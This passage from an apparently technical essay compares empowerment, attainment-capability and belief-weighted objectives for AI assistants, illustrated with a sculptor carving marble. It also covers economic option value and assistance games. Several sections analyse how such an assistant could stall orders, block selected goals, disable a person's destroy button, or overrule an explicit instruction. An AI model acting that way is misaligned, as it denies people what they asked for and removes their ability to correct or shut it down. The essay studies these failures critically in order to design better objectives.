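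Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2, mainly for symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes happens has $\log_2 k$ bits. If chance picks the outcome instead, an exponent of 2 gives $-\log_2 k$.

Here is the sculptor's case with $\gamma_h=0.99$ and $\zeta=2$, taking each of the five end states as a possible goal. (The worked examples in this section are original calculations unless credited otherwise.)

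| Goal | Capability before the cut | Capability with the horse finished |
|---|---|---|
| Uncut block | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0.99 | 1 |
| Lion | 0.99 | 0 |
| Owl | 0.99 | 0 |
| Rubble | 0.99 | 0 |
| Individual power | 2.30 bits | 0 bits |

Finishing the horse therefore still lowers her score, by almost as much as the 2.32 bits of empowerment she lost before. The new measure includes the finished horse, but as one goal among five. Shattering the block also leaves her with one attained goal and 0 bits.

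Measuring attainable goals doesn't solve the problem of the hidden goal either. In the earlier example, one assistant made 99 goals certain and the hundredth impossible, while another gave the person a 90% chance at each of them. Ignoring delay, the first scores 6.63 bits and the second 6.34. This follows from the reliability preference axiom, which requires a person's power to rise whenever capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Between people, Heitzig and Potham require the reverse, so aggregate power should rise when some power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Their assistant would protect the person with the fewest options, but it has a reason to neglect whichever of a person's goals is hardest to reach, and that may be the one the person cares about.

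### Which goals are on the list

The size of the drop depends heavily on which goals the designer includes. If the designer adds "some animal" to the sculptor's five goals, finishing the horse attains two of the six, and her power falls from 2.56 bits to 1. If every non-empty set of the five end states counts as a goal, there are 31 goals, and the finished horse satisfies the 16 that contain it. Her power then falls only from 4.94 bits to 4. When every such set counts, finishing never lowers her power by more than 1 bit, even with 1,000 possible results, because any single result satisfies about half of all the sets.

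This seems to shrink the conflict easily, but it doesn't help tell a horse from rubble, since rubble also satisfies 16 of the 31 sets. The choice of list is also hard to defend. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separately chosen list invites mistakes and manipulation, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making each individual state a goal and allowing no other goals, which removes the designer's discretion but brings back the full loss of 2.30 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an assistant maximising attainment capability can game the choice of goals, a problem they leave to a companion paper on the incentives each measure creates.

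### Why the assistant has to obey eventually

An assistant that refuses every order leaves the sculptor with 0 bits from the start, as it does under the versions of empowerment that include the assistant's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant would "eventually obey", because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal.

I think "eventually" is too vague, and that sentence needs numbers. If every order takes ten steps to carry out, the sculptor's power before the cut falls from 2.30 bits to 2.09, and even a delay of 100 steps leaves her 0.62 bits.

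If the person is patient, the promise of eventual obedience therefore still allows most stalling. It also doesn't protect each goal separately. An assistant that refuses only the horse leaves her with 1.98 bits at every step, so it can still block goals selectively, as described earlier.

Heitzig and Potham themselves predict that the assistant will block a person's choice in one case. They model a person who can pause the assistant or destroy it, and who can do more with its help than without. For most settings of the model, the assistant leaves the pause button working, unless the person is too likely to press it or depends too much on the help. It disables the destroy button, because the person's loss of power would be permanent. A person might have good reasons to destroy the assistant, but the assistant blocks this irreversible choice, as in the example of the sculptor's horse.

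### People who make mistakes

Empowerment assumes that people make the best use of their options. Attainment capability uses a model of how they really behave, so an option that a person would often miss counts for less. This changes how many options the assistant should offer.

Suppose a person picks from a menu of $k$ items, and the odds of picking the one they want rather than any particular other item are $e^{\beta}$ to 1. Heitzig and Potham show that individual power is highest at about $k=(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With $\beta=2$ and the exponent $\zeta=2$, the best menu has six items, from which the person picks correctly 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. An assistant that maximises empowerment would prefer a menu of twenty items, even though the person would then pick correctly only 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits of power.

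The assistant also asks people to confirm their orders because they make mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, but names the wrong one with probability $\epsilon$ each time they speak. Before the person speaks, the assistant commits to the number of matching answers it needs, $k$, including the original order. Once it has heard the same answer $k$ times, it acts and the game ends. If the answers in a round disagree, the round starts again.

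A round can end in three ways. All $k$ answers are right with probability $p_k=(1-\epsilon)^k$, and the person gets what they want. All are wrong with probability $\epsilon^k$, and the assistant does the wrong thing for good. Otherwise, with probability $q_k=1-p_k-\epsilon^k$, they try again. Each round takes $k$ steps, so the capability for either goal is

$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k\,p_k}{1-\gamma_h^k\,q_k}$$

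With a mistake rate of 10%, this gives:

| Orders and confirmations, $k$ | $\gamma_h=0.9$ | $\gamma_h=0.99$ | $\gamma_h=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.810** | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.768 | **0.964** | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.958 | **0.995** |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.941 | 0.994 |

The best number is 1 for the least patient person, 2 for the next and 3 for the most patient. Heitzig and Potham report only the middle case, in which the assistant asks back once. That question cuts the chance of the wrong outcome from 10% to 1.2% and raises the average wait from one step to 2.4. A second question would cut the chance to 0.14% but raise the average wait to 4.1 steps, which isn't worth it at this discount factor.

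At $\gamma_h=0.99$, the best number of questions rises from 1 at a mistake rate of 1% to 2 at 10% and 3 at 30%, then falls to 2 at 48%. At 50%, the answers carry no information, so asking again is pointless.

This hedging is sensible, and it ends after a predictable number of questions, but that number depends on the mistake rate in the assistant's model. If that rate is set at 10%, the assistant asks a sculptor who never misspeaks the same extra question it asks everyone else.

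### What the confirmation result assumes

Heitzig and Potham say their assistant might ask before acting because the order may be a mistake. They also point out that an irreversible action ends the person's power to choose, so delay preserves that power for longer. Only this second reason creates a conflict with someone who is sure of what they want, and the calculation leaves that reason out. It sets $\gamma_r=0$, so the assistant considers only the person's power in the next state, before the person has given any order, and ignores the drop to 0 bits after the decision.

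Their remark that an assistant maximising a discounted channel capacity would obey immediately also leaves out what happens after the decision. Such an assistant doesn't account for mistakes, so it has no reason to ask the person to confirm a choice. Asking would only delay the choice's effect and lower the discounted score.

Heitzig and Potham's own assistant can behave differently if it looks further ahead. As before, set the remaining parameters of their long-term objective to 1, so that a person with $b$ bits adds a penalty of $2^{-b}$ at each step. Take $\gamma_r=0.9$, $\gamma_h=0.99$ and a mistake rate of 10%, and suppose that the person keeps to one goal. The total penalties, where lower is better, are:

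| What the assistant counts | Obey the first order | Ask once more |
|---|---|---|
| The next state only | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Every step, stopping when the outcome is reached | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| Every step, with the outcome lasting forever | 9.63 | 9.02 |

In the middle row, an assistant that looks ahead has less reason to ask than one that doesn't, because each extra step adds a penalty and the ending adds only one penalty. In the bottom row, the same assistant has a reason to ask that is unrelated to mistakes, because the finished outcome keeps adding penalties. So how a model represents endings affects how often the assistant asks, as well as whether it blocks.

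The other assumption is that the assistant commits itself in advance. Suppose it can't, and that a person who never misspeaks has ten steps in which to order A or B. At each step the assistant compares obeying now, which leaves the person with 0 bits, with waiting, which leaves both goals open. Even if the assistant will wait until the last step, the person has at least 0.71 bits until then. So it waits nine times and obeys, as predicted, but only on the tenth step, when refusing would put both goals out of reach.

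A binding promise to act on the first order would have given the person 0.97 bits at the start, so the assistant has a reason to make one if it can. Heitzig and Potham argue more generally that their assistant would make commitments, because people plan better when they know how it will react. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* creates this incentive by modelling people as planning for the worst action that the assistant hasn't ruled out. The prediction that the assistant will obey promptly therefore depends on how well it can bind itself.

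### How attainment and empowerment are related

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation. Imagine an observer who doesn't know which of $N$ equally likely goals a person has, and who watches what happens. Goal revelation is the number of bits the observer learns about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

$$B(s)\;\le\;\text{goal revelation}\;\le\;\text{realised influence}\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

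$B(s)$ is a lower bound calculated from individual power, and it increases with individual power. Realised influence is the information that passes from the person's actions to the states that follow, given how the person actually behaves. $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ is empowerment measured over whole histories, with the person free to react along the way.

If people usually attain the goal they pursue, an observer can guess the goal from the result, so high attainment implies high revelation. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so revelation can't exceed realised influence. Empowerment is the most influence any behaviour could have, so it is at least as large as the influence of the person's actual behaviour.

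The sculptor's goals exclude the uncut block, because the proof doesn't allow goals that are already attained at the start. Over one step, with the same discount factor and exponent as before, the floor is 1.83 bits. Revelation and realised influence are both 2 bits, because the finished piece shows exactly which of the four goals she had. Empowerment is 2.32 bits, because she could also have left the block alone.

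The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction, because empowerment can be high when revelation is zero, as with the board of irrelevant switches described at the beginning. With seven switches, four goals and three steps, the useless board scores 9 bits, while the assistant that makes every goal reachable scores 3.70 bits.

Revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose an assistant carves a lion whenever the sculptor asks for a horse, and a horse whenever she asks for a lion. An observer who knows about the swap can still read her wishes from the result, so no information is lost, but she never gets what she wants. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version, a correct interface delivers the intended one of two goals 90% of the time, and a swapped one never does. Revelation is 0.9 bits for both, while the floor is 0.53 bits for the first and 0 for the second. They cite earlier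 work on assistive interfaces that describes the same effect with keyboards, where shuffling the keys at random leaves the information from keypress to result unchanged.

Attainment capability detects the swap immediately because it depends on whether the result matches the person's goal. This is an advantage over empowerment, and it doesn't require the assistant to know which goal the person has. However, attainment capability measures what the person can still attain, so it falls when finishing a task makes other goals unattainable.

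Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on revelation that a designer could estimate from records of a deployed system. The floor depends on the rate at which people attain the goal they pursue and the average number of goals each interaction satisfies, intended or not. With four goals, a 90% success rate and one goal satisfied per interaction, the floor is 1.37 bits. If the assistant always delivers one of the other three goals instead, the floor is still 0.42 bits, because consistently denying someone a goal also reveals something about which goal it was. A designer looking for selective blocking would therefore do better to watch the success rate, which requires knowing what people wanted in the recorded interactions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training a system on the measurement, because doing so would corrupt the measurement.

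### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how much the measures differ in ordinary cases. In every state the person chose one of eight actions, which led by chance to one of five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. They set the exponent in individual power to 1 and ignored delay.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. The paper gives no such figure for empowerment and the floor, the comparison that matters most for choosing between the two kinds of assistant. It does report a correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.58 between how empowerment and the floor ranked the states, meaning they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order.

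The two rankings agreed on the best state about half the time, whereas two unrelated rankings of 50 states would do so only 2% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore understate the agreement when they describe it as close to a coin flip. The disagreements were also small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement between the rankings fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

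Heitzig and Potham prove that in one-step choices like these, with an exponent of 1 and a person who makes no mistakes, individual power is never lower than empowerment. The floor, which comes from individual power, never exceeds empowerment. The simulation averages followed the same order: 0.27 bits for the floor, 0.59 for empowerment and 1.23 for individual power.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these environments favour agreement between the two measures because they contain no irrelevant switches or swapped goals. They also last a single step, so no one achieves a goal and then has to live with fewer options. The two measures agree almost exactly on the sculptor's decision to cut, and both count the finished horse as a loss. Changing that requires giving some goals more weight than others. For example, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average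 weighted by what the assistant believes the person wants, which a later section works out.

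## When keeping options open is rational and when it stops paying

Empowerment and individual power both fall when the sculptor carves the horse, even if she has never wanted to make anything else. A person who cares only about getting what she wants can also have a good reason to keep options open, but that reason depends on what she doesn't know yet. Economists have worked out how much options are worth to such a person and when she should stop paying for them. (The worked examples are again original arithmetic unless credited to someone.)

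### Not knowing what one will want

Suppose a diner books a restaurant today and orders tomorrow. If she already knows her tastes, she can judge each menu by its best dish, so a menu with fish and steak is worth exactly as much to her as the better of the two alone. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who may prefer the longer menu to either of the shorter ones. They have a preference for flexibility, which means that they rate a menu at least as highly as any part of it. Kreps proved that, given one further consistency condition, they choose as if they were uncertain about their own later tastes. The value of a menu $M$ is then

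$$U(M)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in M}u_s(x)$$

where $s$ runs over the tastes the person might turn out to have, and $u_s(x)$ is the value of item $x$ under taste $s$, weighted by how likely that taste is.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the sculptor will want a horse and a 10% chance that she will want an owl, and that getting what she wants is worth 1:

| What she can still make | Value by Kreps's formula | Empowerment (bits) |
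|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.9 | 0 |
| Horse or owl | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, owl, lion or rubble | 1 | 2 |

The owl adds value because she might want it. The lion and the rubble add none, although they double the number of outcomes. If she is certain to want the horse, all three menus are worth 1.

The theorem shows only that people's choices are consistent with uncertainty, not that people really are uncertain. Many different lists of tastes can fit the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removed most of this ambiguity by using choices among a richer set of menus. Both that paper and Nehring (1999) connect the preference for flexibility with unforeseen contingencies, so a person can sensibly want to keep options open without being able to say what for.

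Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant because it serves no dessert. Empowerment can't represent this preference, because adding an outcome never lowers the score.

### What waiting can teach

Options are also worth keeping when a person knows her tastes but not the facts. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined this for land that can't be restored after development. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

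The missing amount is the quasi-option value, the extra worth of a reversible choice when information is on its way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it in a form that amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X,Y)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[X],\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the uncertain values of preserving and developing the land next period. The first term, where the planner learns the values before picking the better option, is never less than the second, where the planner picks in advance using averages.

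The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example with a forest. Preserving the forest through both periods yields a total of 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it in the first period and then converting it to farmland yields 140 either way. If both cases are equally likely, a planner who waits to find out before choosing expects $(320+140)/2=230$. A planner who decides in advance expects 190 from preserving and 140 from converting, so the quasi-option value is $230-190=40$. If the planner learns nothing by waiting, the quasi-option value is zero.

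How the information arrives also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But much of what people need to know about their own goals doesn't come just from waiting. A couple can learn a little about parenthood by looking after a friend's child, but they learn most of it by having one. An assistant that delays their decision preserves their options but gives them little new information.

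Estimates of quasi-option value vary widely. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the chance to learn more for a year was worth over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup. In a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

### Two goals and one period of waiting

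The smallest useful case has two goals. A person wants A with probability $p \geq 1/2$ and otherwise wants B. Getting the goal she wants is worth 1, getting the other is worth 0, and she can't undo her choice. If she waits one period, she finds out which she wants, but the delay multiplies the payoff by $d$.

Committing to A now is worth $p$ on average. Waiting is worth $d$, because she is then sure to choose correctly. So waiting is better only if $d$ is greater than $p$. With $d=0.95$:

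| Probability that she wants A | Commit to A now | Wait, then choose | Gain from waiting | Empowerment before committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1 bit |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 bit |

When she is certain, waiting only makes her worse off. But her empowerment is 1 bit in every row (counting A and B as the outcomes), so an assistant that maximises it has as much reason to delay her when she has made up her mind as when she has no idea which to choose.

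The value of waiting also has an upper limit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that for an all-or-nothing choice, the option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision. Here, learning the answer immediately would raise her expected payoff from $p$ to 1, a gain of $1-p$. If she is 90% sure, keeping B open can't be worth more than 0.1, however little she loses by waiting.

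The case for waiting also depends on the choice being irreversible. If she could start with A and switch to B for free on discovering a mistake, starting now would be worth $p+(1-p)d$, which is never less than $d$. (How people feel about choices they can reverse is a different question, which a later section covers.)

Information often comes in pieces, and then she has to decide when she knows enough. Suppose she starts with no idea which goal she wants, and each period brings a hint that is right 80% of the time. The best plan is to act once the hints for one goal outnumber those for the other by a certain margin:

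| Value kept per period of delay, $d$ | Margin at which to act | Her confidence by then | Average wait | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 hint | 80% | 1 period | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 2 hints | 94% | 2.9 periods | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 3 hints | 98% | 4.8 periods | 0.94 |

A more patient person waits for more evidence, but she still acts before she is certain. At $d=0.99$, waiting for a margin of four hints would slightly lower her expected payoff. An assistant that estimates goals faces a similar problem, as the next section explains.

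### When an investor should act

Businesses face this decision whenever they consider spending money they can't get back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs \$800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for \$100 now. Next year the price will move to \$150 or \$50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth \$300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth \$386, so the firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

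The firm should instead build now if the probability of a price rise is above about 88%, or if the odds are even but the factory costs less than \$642. It should also build now if it can't build later, because waiting would then preserve no option.

In that example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1986, found the rule for a project whose value keeps fluctuating. One of their examples is a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would damage the park for good, whereas a government can reverse a decision not to build. In Pindyck's notation, with $b$ for his Greek letter, the rule is to invest once the project's value $V$ reaches a certain multiple of its cost $I$:

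$$\frac{V}{I}=\frac{b}{b-1},\qquad b=\frac12-\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

The interest rate is $r$, and the volatility $\sigma$ measures how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year. The forgone yield $\delta$ is what the investor misses each year by not owning the finished project, such as the rent from a block of flats, as a fraction of the project's value.

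With $r$ and $\delta$ both at 4% and a volatility of 20%, $b$ and the ratio are both 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If volatility is 10%, the ratio is 1.42, and it falls to 1 as volatility approaches zero. Greater uncertainty makes an option more valuable but its owner slower to use it. Pindyck thinks this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

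The forgone yield has an even larger effect. With the interest rate still at 4%, the ratios are:

| Forgone yield per year | No uncertainty | Volatility of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 | 1.39 |
| 4% | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 2 | 3.41 |
| 1% | 4 | 6.37 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 60.3 |
| 0 | Never invest | Never invest |

In the lower rows, waiting is worthwhile even without uncertainty, because the project's value is expected to grow while the investor holds on to the money. Pindyck notes that an investor who gave up no yield by waiting would never invest, however profitable the project.

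An assistant that only counts options falls in the bottom row. It assigns no value to anything the sculptor gets from having a finished horse, so it counts no loss while the block stays uncut, like an investor who thinks waiting costs nothing. Telling it what she wants doesn't help, because the bottom row is the same with or without uncertainty.

Adding a reward for finishing makes waiting less attractive to the assistant, which is why it helps when the weight on empowerment is low enough. But while an investor has less reason to wait for information as uncertainty falls, the assistant gets the same empowerment reward for an uncut block after the sculptor has decided what to carve as it did before.

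Opportunities can also disappear during the wait. McDonald and Siegel show that, in their model, a chance of the project suddenly becoming worthless has the same effect as a higher interest rate and makes earlier action worthwhile. With the figures that gave a ratio of 2, a 4% chance per year lowers it to 1.64, and a 10% chance to 1.46. The couple who want a child face this kind of risk, since they may not be able to have one later. The OECD similarly points out that postponing climate controls avoids committing money too early, but the warming in the meantime may itself be irreversible.

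### If tastes change later

A defender of the assistant could reply that even a person who is certain today may want something else in ten years. Kreps's formula is about later tastes, so it partly supports this reply. How much delay is justified depends on how likely the person's tastes are to change and whether waiting would reveal the change in time.

Suppose the sculptor now wants a horse, and a finished horse gives her 1 unit of enjoyment a year for as long as she still wants it. Each year there is a 2% chance that she switches permanently to wanting an owl. For simplicity, ignore death, and let each year's enjoyment count for 96% as much as the previous year's. An owl that she will want forever is then worth 25 units when she starts to enjoy it. If she delays the horse by a year, she loses 1 unit for certain but has a 2% chance of avoiding carving the wrong animal. That chance is worth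 $0.96\times0.02\times25=0.48$ units, which is less than the 1 unit she loses, so she should carve the horse now.

Waiting would be better if her chance of switching were above about 4.2% a year. She would then do best to wait until her tastes changed, which could take decades, because another year of still wanting the horse would not change the odds. That might be good advice for a teenager choosing a tattoo, whose present taste is likely to give way to a lasting one.

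But suppose her tastes never settle, and each year she is as likely to switch from horse to owl as from owl back to horse. If she waits a year, she will face the same problem with one year less to enjoy the result. She loses by waiting, whatever the chance of switching, because waiting never makes her choice safer.

*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that, under certain conditions, uncertainty about future preferences justifies conservation in the same way as a lower discount rate on future benefits. This strengthens the case for protecting a forest, whose benefits last far into the future. But a finished statue can also give enjoyment for decades, so giving the future more weight doesn't necessarily favour leaving the marble uncut.

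Uncertainty about later tastes does justify giving up some enjoyment for the ability to change course. If the sculptor can remake a clay figure with no loss whenever her tastes change, clay protects her without making her wait. With a 2% yearly chance of one permanent change, a marble horse is worth 16.9 units to her, and a clay figure that she enjoyed just as much would be worth 25. She should therefore choose clay if she would enjoy it at least 68% as much as marble. If the chance of a change is only 0.5% a year, clay has to be at least 89% as enjoyable, and if she is sure that her tastes won't change, it has to be as enjoyable as marble. An assistant can reasonably tell her about clay before she starts, but if she would enjoy marble enough to make up for the risk, it should help her carve the marble now.

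## How an assistant can hold back while unsure and commit once it knows

An assistant doesn't need a reward for open options in order to protect them. If it earns reward only when the person gets what she wants, and it doesn't yet know what that is, it does best to put off whatever it can't undo. Once it finds out, that reason disappears and it can finish the job. (The calculations in this section are original unless credited to someone.)

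### Making the crust before asking about the filling

Shah, Freire and colleagues argued for this kind of assistant in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. As Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, all three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she returns, and then finish.

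Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in two hours. Each hour of delay multiplies the value of the right pie by 0.9, and a wrong pie is worth nothing.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance that it is the right pie | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling now | 2 hours | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Do nothing until Alice answers | 4 hours | 1 | 0.66 |
| Make the crust, then ask | 3 hours | 1 | 0.73 |

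Guessing would beat the third plan only if the robot were more than 90% sure of the filling, but 81% would be enough to beat the second plan. The robot loses less by waiting if it does the shared work first, so it can hold out for more certainty about the filling.

An empowerment-based assistant might make the crust too, but it would count adding any filling as a loss of 1.58 bits, even after Alice had answered.

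Shah contrasts this robot with one built from two separate parts, where the first estimates what the person wants and the second acts on the estimate. The second part can't plan around a question that the first will ask later. Alternating between them doesn't help, because neither accounts for what the other will do later. In an assistance game, a single planner does both jobs, so it can include asking Alice as a step in the recipe.

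A single planner is also less likely to ask needless questions. Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens landed. The answers would reveal something about her preferences, but a robot that plans its learning and its actions together asks only when the answer could change what it does. It can also learn by watching Alice. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

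All this describes an ideal agent. Shah points out that finding its best plan is computationally intractable in general, because the robot must track the probability of every possible set of preferences.

### Helping with several goals until they diverge

Five years earlier, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had found a cheaper approximation for robot arms that a person steers by joystick. Most earlier systems guessed the likeliest goal and helped with that one, often in proportion to their confidence. If two cups stand close together, such a system may do very little until late in the movement. Javdani and colleagues instead had the robot choose the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost:

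$$Q(b,a,u)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the robot's belief that the user wants object $g$, $x$ is the position of the arm and $u$ is the user's current command. $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then acting as well as possible for $g$. When both cups are ahead of the hand, moving forward lowers the cost for both, so the robot moves forward before it knows which one the user wants. Once the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, and the robot's help depends on how confident it is about which cup the user wants.

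The formula assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the next step, so the robot never acts just to gather information. This works well with a joystick, because the user sends information all the time. It would work less well for Alice's robot, which would stand beside the finished crust without asking about the filling, because it would expect to learn it at the next step.

Ten people with experience in robotics tried the method on a canteen, a block and a cup, picking up each object once with the new method and once with a system that guessed a single goal. They were significantly faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). But they didn't prefer it, giving it an average of 4.1 on a seven-point scale of whether they would like to use it, compared with 4.9 for the single-goal system. On a scale from 1 for the single-goal system to 7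 for the new method, their average preference was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with ten people.

Some users complained of unexpected movements, and those who preferred the older system often steered against the new one. One person who liked the new method stopped giving any input in the direction that all three objects shared, and corrected the arm only when it had to move toward one of them. So helping toward several possible goals at once can save effort but make people feel less in control. Users still made the final decision, because the hand closed only when they pressed a button.

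*AssistanceZero* (2025) took on a larger problem than earlier work. It presents an assistant that helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing in advance what it should look like. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the reward, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan under uncertainty. In a study, human players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than on their own. However, a misplaced block is easy to remove, so the study tests help under uncertainty more than the decision to commit.

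In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) study irreparable mistakes in a setting where the algorithm can ask for help. They prove that any algorithm that avoids such mistakes in this setting also earns close to the best possible reward per step in the long run. At least in that setting, then, caution about irreversible steps need not stop an assistant from finishing its task.

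### Weighting each goal by how likely it is

The belief-weighted average that Heitzig and Potham suggest is a middle way between their own measure and an assistance game. The assistant starts out ignorant of the person's goals and forms beliefs about them as it watches. With an exponent of 2, individual power becomes

$$I_b(s)=\log_2\sum_g b(g)\,C^g(s)^2$$

They propose this in a few sentences and don't work out an example, but the sculptor's five outcomes are enough for one. Let $q$ be the assistant's belief that she wants the horse, and spread the rest evenly over the uncut block, the lion, the owl and rubble. With the same capabilities as before, the score rises when she finishes the horse if

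$$q>\frac{1+3\gamma_h^2}{5-\gamma_h^2}$$

The threshold is 0.82 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.98 at 0.99. The table gives the change in her score, in bits, when the horse is finished:

| Belief that she wants the horse | $\gamma_h=0.9$ | $\gamma_h=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (all five equally likely) | −2.08 | −2.30 |
| 50% | −0.74 | −0.97 |
| 90% | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| 99% | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| 100% | +0.30 | +0.03 |

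In the first row, the assistant knows nothing and the loss is the same as under the original measure. In the last row, finishing is an improvement, which it never was under empowerment or POWER. The improvement is small because carving the horse now saves her only one step of delay, while carving the wrong animal leaves her with nothing. The investor's reasoning from the previous section applies here, with a threshold close to the value that remains after a delay.

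The threshold falls if the sculptor is slow to reply. Suppose she certainly wants one of the four carved results but can't get any of them for $m$ steps unless the assistant acts. The assistant should then act once $q$ exceeds $\gamma_h^{2m}$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold is 0.98 for one step, 0.82 for ten and 0.13 for a hundred. If she were away on holiday for a hundred steps, the assistant could therefore carve something she probably doesn't want, so a designer may want a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on the delay.

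Weighting by belief also discourages selective blocking. Under the original measure, refusing only the horse lowered the assistant's score by about 0.3 bits. If the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the horse, refusing it lowers the score by 3.3 bits. With that belief and a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant still scores slightly higher with the block uncut than with the horse finished. But if she starts carving a horse herself, that is further evidence of what she wants, and it may well raise the assistant's belief above the threshold at which finishing the horse scores higher.

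As with the earlier objectives, the result depends on how the model treats endings, and the belief update can't correct a badly modelled one. In the long-term version from before, with the assistant's own discount factor at 0.9, suppose the assistant can carve the horse now or one step later, learning nothing in between. If the finished horse goes on adding penalties forever, the threshold stays at 0.98. If the model stops counting penalties at the finished horse, the threshold falls to about 0.10, so the assistant would rather carve a horse at once than wait, even when all five results are equally likely.

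### What a plain instruction should count for

So far the assistant has been guessing, but the sculptor can also tell it "horse". Suppose she names the wrong result 10% of the time, with each of the four wrong results equally likely. If the assistant initially considers all five results equally likely, one instruction makes it 90% sure. That is enough to act at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.99. A second matching answer makes it 99.7% sure, which is enough for both. At these settings, the belief threshold gives the same number of questions as Heitzig and Potham's confirmation model.

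The calculation is less reassuring for someone with unusual wishes, who has to repeat herself more than other people do even though she is no more likely to misspeak. If the assistant initially gives the owl a 1% chance, a sculptor's first request for an owl raises it to 27%, her second to 93%, and her third to 99.8%.

The problem is worse when the assistant starts out very confident. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that she wants a horse, and she says "owl". By the same arithmetic, it is still 99.0% sure that she misspoke and wants a horse. That is above both thresholds, so it carves the horse even though she has just asked for an owl. A second "owl" would lower its confidence to 75%, but by then the horse may be finished.

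An assistant that treats an instruction purely as evidence can therefore overrule it. One way to prevent this is for the assistant to treat the instruction both as evidence for the goal the person names and as a ban on irreversible steps towards a different one. If the assistant doubts that she meant the owl, it can ask, but it can't act on its own guess. The ban seems justified even when the guess is usually right, because the marble is hers and an extra question is a much smaller burden to her than a wrong statue.

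The assistant should also limit how many questions it asks. Asking again catches slips of the tongue, but not a settled belief that the assistant considers mistaken, because the sculptor will give the same answer every time. After one clear confirmation, further questions mostly annoy her.

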